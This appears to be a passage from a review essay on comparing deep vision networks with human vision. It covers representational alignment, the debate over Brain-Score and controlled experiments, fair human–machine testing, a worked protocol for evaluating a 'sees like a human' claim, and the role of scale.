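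This makes it likely that tuned networks' mistakes are less absurd, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns similarities rather than wrong labels. A direct test would compare tuned and untuned networks of equal accuracy, counting how many of their mistakes stay within the right broad category. Measuring error consistency would not be enough, because it ignores which wrong answer an observer gives.

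Such a change could matter even if robustness, measured by accuracy, stays the same. Accuracy counts all wrong labels equally, but some errors matter less in practice. For example, a driver-assistance system that mistakes a van for a bus will probably still brake.

### Why moderate alignment can do worse

"Representational alignment" is the similarity between how a model and how people organise images. The term does not refer to whether a system pursues the right goals. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They found a U-shaped relationship between representational alignment and few-shot learning performance, so more alignment does not always help. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of five networks.

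| Test images | Most aligned | Closest to average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Renditions, such as paintings and toys | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

They had predicted a U shape for few-shot learning from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student only by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" If the student's view of the world reverses a share ε of the answers, each answer carries

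1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no reversals this is 1 bit. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At ε = 0.5 it is zero, because the answers are no better than coin tosses. At ε = 0.9 it is back to 0.53, since a student who knows that most answers are reversed can simply flip them.

The theory probably doesn't explain the real networks with the lowest alignment. They would benefit in this way only if they disagreed with people systematically. Unaligned networks' judgements are more likely to be unrelated to people's than opposed to them, and the formula gives unrelated networks the worst result. In the THINGS test, for instance, the least human-like network that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined scored 34.84%, almost exactly chance. A simpler explanation is that some families of networks happen to combine low alignment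 with good performance. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention one, BEiT, whose members all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

The groups in the table are also tiny, and the averages are not adjusted for differences in ordinary accuracy. After this adjustment, distance from average alignment explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in accuracy on these images across all 491 networks. For ImageNet-A, a straight line fitted better than a U-shaped curve. Distance from average alignment explained more of the variation in one-shot learning, about 20%.

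The U shape compares different networks rather than following one as its alignment rises, so it does not show that tuning a network part of the way towards human judgements would make it worse. Muttenthaler's student networks mostly started with low alignment, ended with high alignment and improved on most tests. Testing them at intermediate points would show whether performance dips along the way. Neither study measured resistance to computed attacks. Hoak and colleagues found that human-like behaviour overall was a very weak predictor of such resistance.

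### Whose judgements, and at what cost

Muttenthaler and colleagues paid each participant in their new test £7.70 plus a £0.77 bonus for 330 choices, or about 2.6 pence per choice. At that rate, 10 million human choices would cost roughly £257,000, and collecting five opinions on each triplet would cost nearly £1.3 million. Using a teacher model to imitate human choices avoids this expense, but every student model inherits any mistakes the teacher makes.

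Fewer triplets might be enough, since cutting their number a hundredfold preserved most of the gain in few-shot learning. Collecting 100,000 human choices would cost only about £2,600. But tuning directly on the 4.7 million THINGS choices had failed, so the number of choices cannot be the main obstacle. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that how the triplets were picked and the use of probabilities may explain the difference in results. This could be tested with a modest set of well-chosen triplets, each judged by several people.

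The volunteers in the new test were 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and recruited online. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that individuals and cultures may organise objects differently. A teacher model fitted to pooled choices learns a single compromise between those choices. Importance maps and averaged labels have the same problem.

Even one person's judgements change with the task. Robbins and colleagues point out that people packing a box care most about a mug's size, while people filling a cupboard put it with other cups and glasses. The odd-one-out task doesn't specify a purpose, so the teacher learns a single answer for every situation. Two of the three researchers have since studied this problem with others in a conference poster, *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues, 2026).

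## Fair comparison and joint work between psychologists and machine-learning researchers

Networks tuned on human judgements agree with people more often, and networks trained on brain recordings give more brain-like responses. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree on how much such a match reveals about how a network works. Their longest public argument over this was in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published a critique of networks as models of human vision with nearly 30 replies.

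### Good predictions from the wrong features

Researchers who call deep networks the best models of human vision usually do so because these networks classify photographs most accurately and best predict people's mistakes and brain responses. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object that a network could do all this using different features from the brain. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have different mechanisms.

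Some of the team tested this by training a network on photographs in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the category. The network learned to use the patch. They then checked whether the network and monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT) treated the same pictures as similar. When categories that IT treats as similar had patches in nearby positions, the network matched IT almost as well as one trained on ordinary photographs, even though the monkeys had never seen the patches.

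The team chose the patch positions on purpose, so the experiment shows that a high score can mislead, but not how often it does. Ordinary photographs pose a similar risk, because shape and texture usually go together in them and a network's responses to texture could predict a brain's responses to shape. This fits Loke and colleagues' finding that scrambled pictures predicted brain activity as well as intact ones.

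The benchmarks also had practical weaknesses. At the time, Brain-Score's score for the inferior temporal (IT) cortex relied on data from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one test of the primary visual cortex, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with a score of 0.245.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely instead on controlled experiments, which change one property of an image and keep the rest the same. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example in which an object keeps the same parts, but the upper part is moved below the lower one. People change their answer, but the network does not. An average score over thousands of varied photographs would not reveal this difference or show how to fix it.

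### The replies

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, replied that the critics had no better model and that any controlled experiment can become a benchmark. They had already turned Baker and Elder's test with "Frankenstein" silhouettes into one, and some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data. This weakens Baker and Elder's conclusion about deep networks in general, although DiCarlo and colleagues do not name the networks. They also noted that two of the studies cited against networks had not tested any people, so those studies could not show a difference from human vision.

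Golan, Taylor and colleagues call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false dichotomy. A controlled experiment answers a precise question, but it depends on the experimenter's theory of what to vary. Natural photographs cover more of what vision has to do but may not distinguish between rival mechanisms. Golan and colleagues also see neural networks as a language for expressing hypotheses. A failed test refutes the hypothesis expressed by the network tested, but other networks could still pass. As they acknowledge, no experiment can therefore refute neural networks as a class, so a claim about human vision has to name a particular network.

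Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise defended networks as a general framework for psychology. In their response, Bowers and colleagues said that they had never wanted to abandon networks and expected them to play an important role. They still rejected the view that a serious model must take images as input, because that requirement excludes older psychological theories that explain many experiments but cannot process a photograph. They also argued that models should aim to explain vision rather than predict data.

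Researchers can settle part of the dispute by saying what they want a model for. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish tools from models, and argue that a network can predict well and still explain little because nobody understands how its millions of connections produce an answer. They also describe a thought experiment with two sets of images. The first would combine adversarial examples with objects seen from slightly unusual angles, which people would recognise and networks would not. The second would contain distorted images that networks classify correctly and people usually get wrong. If people and networks recognised objects in the same way, nobody could put together both sets.

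### When a failure is only a matter of the test

Controlled experiments can mislead too, if the test handicaps one side. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, so they expect objects to fall. Yet they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, perhaps simply because they cannot control their hands well.

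Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can place human limits on the machine, as Elsayed and colleagues did with an artificial retina. They can place a machine's limits on people, such as by having them choose from a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the task separately for people and machines.

The third method removed one apparent difference between people and networks. Researchers had shown people smaller and smaller crops of photographs and found that their accuracy stayed high down to a critical size, then dropped sharply. Networks' accuracy on the same crops declined gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects by a fundamentally different process. But the researchers had selected the crops by testing people. When another team selected crops by testing a network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply. The network needed different crops,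 so it probably still relied on different features, but the way its accuracy declined was no longer evidence of a different kind of process.

Another gap remained in judging whether two shapes were the same. Nine convolutional networks were at or near chance on this task, although they learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight could not explain the people's success, and both sides chose between the same two answers. Firestone limits the conclusion to networks of this kind and mentions a different design that solved the task by brute force, so the result provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

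Researchers can also set the standard for machines too high. Firestone remarks that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural Brain-Score, despite having a human brain. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

### Claims of human-level accuracy

The opposite mistake is to make the test too easy for the machine. In 2017, the last year of the ImageNet competition, 29 of the 38 teams exceeded 95% accuracy, which many people took as matching or beating human performance. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, object that such claims often rely on a scoring rule that accepts an answer if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. The networks also choose from a fixed list of labels on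 which they have trained extensively.

Kul and Wills compared people and networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. In one experiment, both groups chose from about ten labels. In another, people typed any name they liked and the networks chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The table shows the results for CoCa, the best network overall, which was trained on images and text.

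| Task | People, 50 ms | People, longer viewing | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten labels | 86% | 92% (200 ms) | 92% |
| Open naming, whole photograph | 71% | 94% (no time limit) | 70% |
| Open naming, cropped to the object | 83% | 96% (no time limit) | 75% |

The same network therefore matched people who had 200 ms and a short list of labels, but fell 24 points behind people who could look at the whole photograph for as long as they liked. The 24-point gap is somewhat unfair to CoCa because, for the naming experiment, Kul and Wills used only photographs that all eight volunteers in an earlier test had named correctly, which removed many of the pictures that people find hard. The categories also differed slightly between the experiments, so the longer list is not the only reason for the fall from 92% to 70%.

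CoCa's answers also matched people's more closely than the other networks' answers did, but this is weak evidence that it sees as people do. Kul and Wills calculated κ from the labels observers chose, whereas error consistency uses only whether each answer was right. Suppose two observers each label 92% of images correctly, with ten equally common labels and unrelated mistakes. They give the same label about 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so κ is (0.847 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or 0.83. Agreement between people at 200 ms was only slightly higher, at 0.88. Kul and Wills warn that higher accuracy can raise agreement without making the mistakes more similar.

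### Testing a claim that a model "sees like a human"

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue that claims about an algorithm's success need rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. The criticisms above and the lessons of earlier studies of attacks suggest a protocol for such comparisons.

Suppose a laboratory announces a network with an artificial retina that "sees like a human". The laboratory reports that the network is 90% accurate on noisy photographs, compared with 84% for people, and 58% accurate under a PGD attack at 4/255. These figures are invented.

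The testers first preregister the study by publishing their predictions and planned analysis before they collect any data. "Sees like a human" is too vague to test, so they predict that the network's mistakes will match people's as closely as people's match one another's, and that rearranging an object's parts will reduce the network's accuracy and people's accuracy equally. They also fix the number of volunteers and the rules for excluding anyone. In a real example of a claim precise enough to test, Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of at most 1% per pixel can make people mistake bananas for a crocodile. To refute it, someone would have to show people the picture for at least 100 to 200 ms in central vision and offer only "bananas" and "crocodile" as answers.

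Next, the testers match the conditions. The laboratory's volunteers saw each picture for 50 ms and typed a name, while the network chose from 16 labels. In the new test, both choose from the 16 labels and the volunteers see each picture for 200 ms. The testers also remove detail from the network's images that the volunteers' screens cannot show. This matters most for attacks, since Firestone points out that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary display. People now score 91% and the network 88%, so the network no longer leads. The testers also report the 97% scored by a second group of volunteers with unlimited time, because people outside a laboratory can usually look for longer.

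The testers compare mistakes only on the noisier pictures, where mistakes are common enough to measure. Error consistency averages 0.45 between pairs of volunteers and 0.60 between each volunteer and the majority answer of the others. The second figure is a rough estimate of the noise ceiling. The network's error consistency with individual volunteers averages 0.27, less than half the ceiling, so the first prediction fails.

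The testers then vary one factor at a time. Rearranging the parts of each object reduces people's accuracy from 91% to 62% but the network's only from 88% to 85%. The network therefore makes little use of the arrangement, and the second prediction fails too. To measure the artificial retina's contribution, the testers retrain the network without it, using the same images and several random starting points. Accuracy averages 87%, so the retina adds about one point, and most of the network's robustness to noise must come from something else.

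Finally, they design attacks for the network's particular defence. The artificial retina adds random noise, which may mask the gradient, as in VOneNet, so the testers average the gradient over many runs at each step and also use attacks that need no gradient. Accuracy under attack falls from 58% to 9%. The laboratory can still make the useful but much narrower claim that its network recognises noisy photographs in 16 categories nearly as well as people do after a brief look.

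### The argument from scale

Some researchers doubt that engineers need psychology, because larger training sets have improved robustness more than designs taken from biology have. The evidence is strong for altered images, where more training data improved robustness more than any other change in Geirhos and colleagues' benchmark. In Kul and Wills's study, the best-performing model was CoCa, which was trained on billions of images with text and whose design doesn't copy any part of the brain. The convolutional networks it beat were trained on 1.3 million images.

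One reply is that the extra data has not made networks see as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that networks' strategies are moving further from people's as networks become larger and more accurate. They propose better data and learning algorithms, so they don't dispute that training matters. But an engineer may not care about the mismatch unless it helps predict when a network will fail.

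In another reply, which does concern robustness, Wichmann and Geirhos argue that a bigger collection of photographs can repeat the biases of a smaller one. Photographers often show animals in sharp focus against a blurred background, so a network can detect an animal partly from the blur. Millions more pictures taken the same way would only strengthen this shortcut. Even a carefully copied dataset can expose such weaknesses. When researchers built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, networks' accuracy fell by 10% to 12%.

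The comparison between scaled-up and biologically inspired networks is also uneven. CoCa and the convolutional networks differ in design and training method as well as data, and Kul and Wills recommend training different networks on the same images to separate these effects. Most of the biologically inspired networks have trained on only about a million images, so their small gains don't show what the same ideas would add to a much larger network. More data has improved robustness to adversarial attacks mainly when combined with adversarial training.

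### How joint projects divided the work

The evidence for the benefits of scale came from joint work. The model-vs-human benchmark took its brief, masked trials and its measure of shared mistakes from vision science, and its 52 networks from machine learning. The human trials allowed the researchers to show that some networks had overtaken people, as well as to rank the networks against each other. Because the networks were so varied, the researchers could also show how much the training data mattered.

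Other projects have started with a puzzle about human perception. Anderson, Storrs and Fleming describe research on why people misjudge how glossy a surface is. Experiments showed that the judgement depends on the surface's shape and lighting as well as its material, and then traced the errors to the pattern of reflections in the image. A network the researchers later trained on the correct answers did not predict people's judgements, but networks that learned to summarise and predict images without labels made the same errors as people. The psychologists' experiments had identified which errors a good model should make, and the results from the networks suggested how learning could produce them.

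Networks also let psychologists control a learner's whole visual experience, which they cannot do with people. De Vries and colleagues tested two networks on a colour-matching task adapted from research on pigeons. The network trained to recognise objects divided colours into categories much as people do, while the one trained to classify scenes did not. This suggests that learning to recognise objects may help shape human colour categories. Yovel and Abudarham propose similar experiments on why faces are so much harder to recognise upside down, an effect also found in some networks.

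In Brain-Score, neuroscientists and psychologists contribute recordings and experiments, machine-learning researchers contribute networks, and the platform tests every network in the same way. Its leaderboard had more than 200 networks when Bowers and colleagues wrote. They complained that Brain-Score averages over the conditions of controlled experiments, including those in model-vs-human, so its scores don't show how each experimental change affects a network. Publishing a separate score for each condition would largely answer this objection and keep the shared tests.

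Few people are trained to do both halves of such work. Li and Mur, in another reply to Bowers and colleagues, note that psychology courses often leave out the programming needed for realistic experiments, while computer science courses often leave out theories of human cognition. Incentives are another obstacle. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* quotes an argument that peer review encourages researchers to highlight similarities between networks and people and to downplay differences. A joint team could resist this by agreeing in advance on images for which its members expect different results. These could include controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks classify differently with high confidence.
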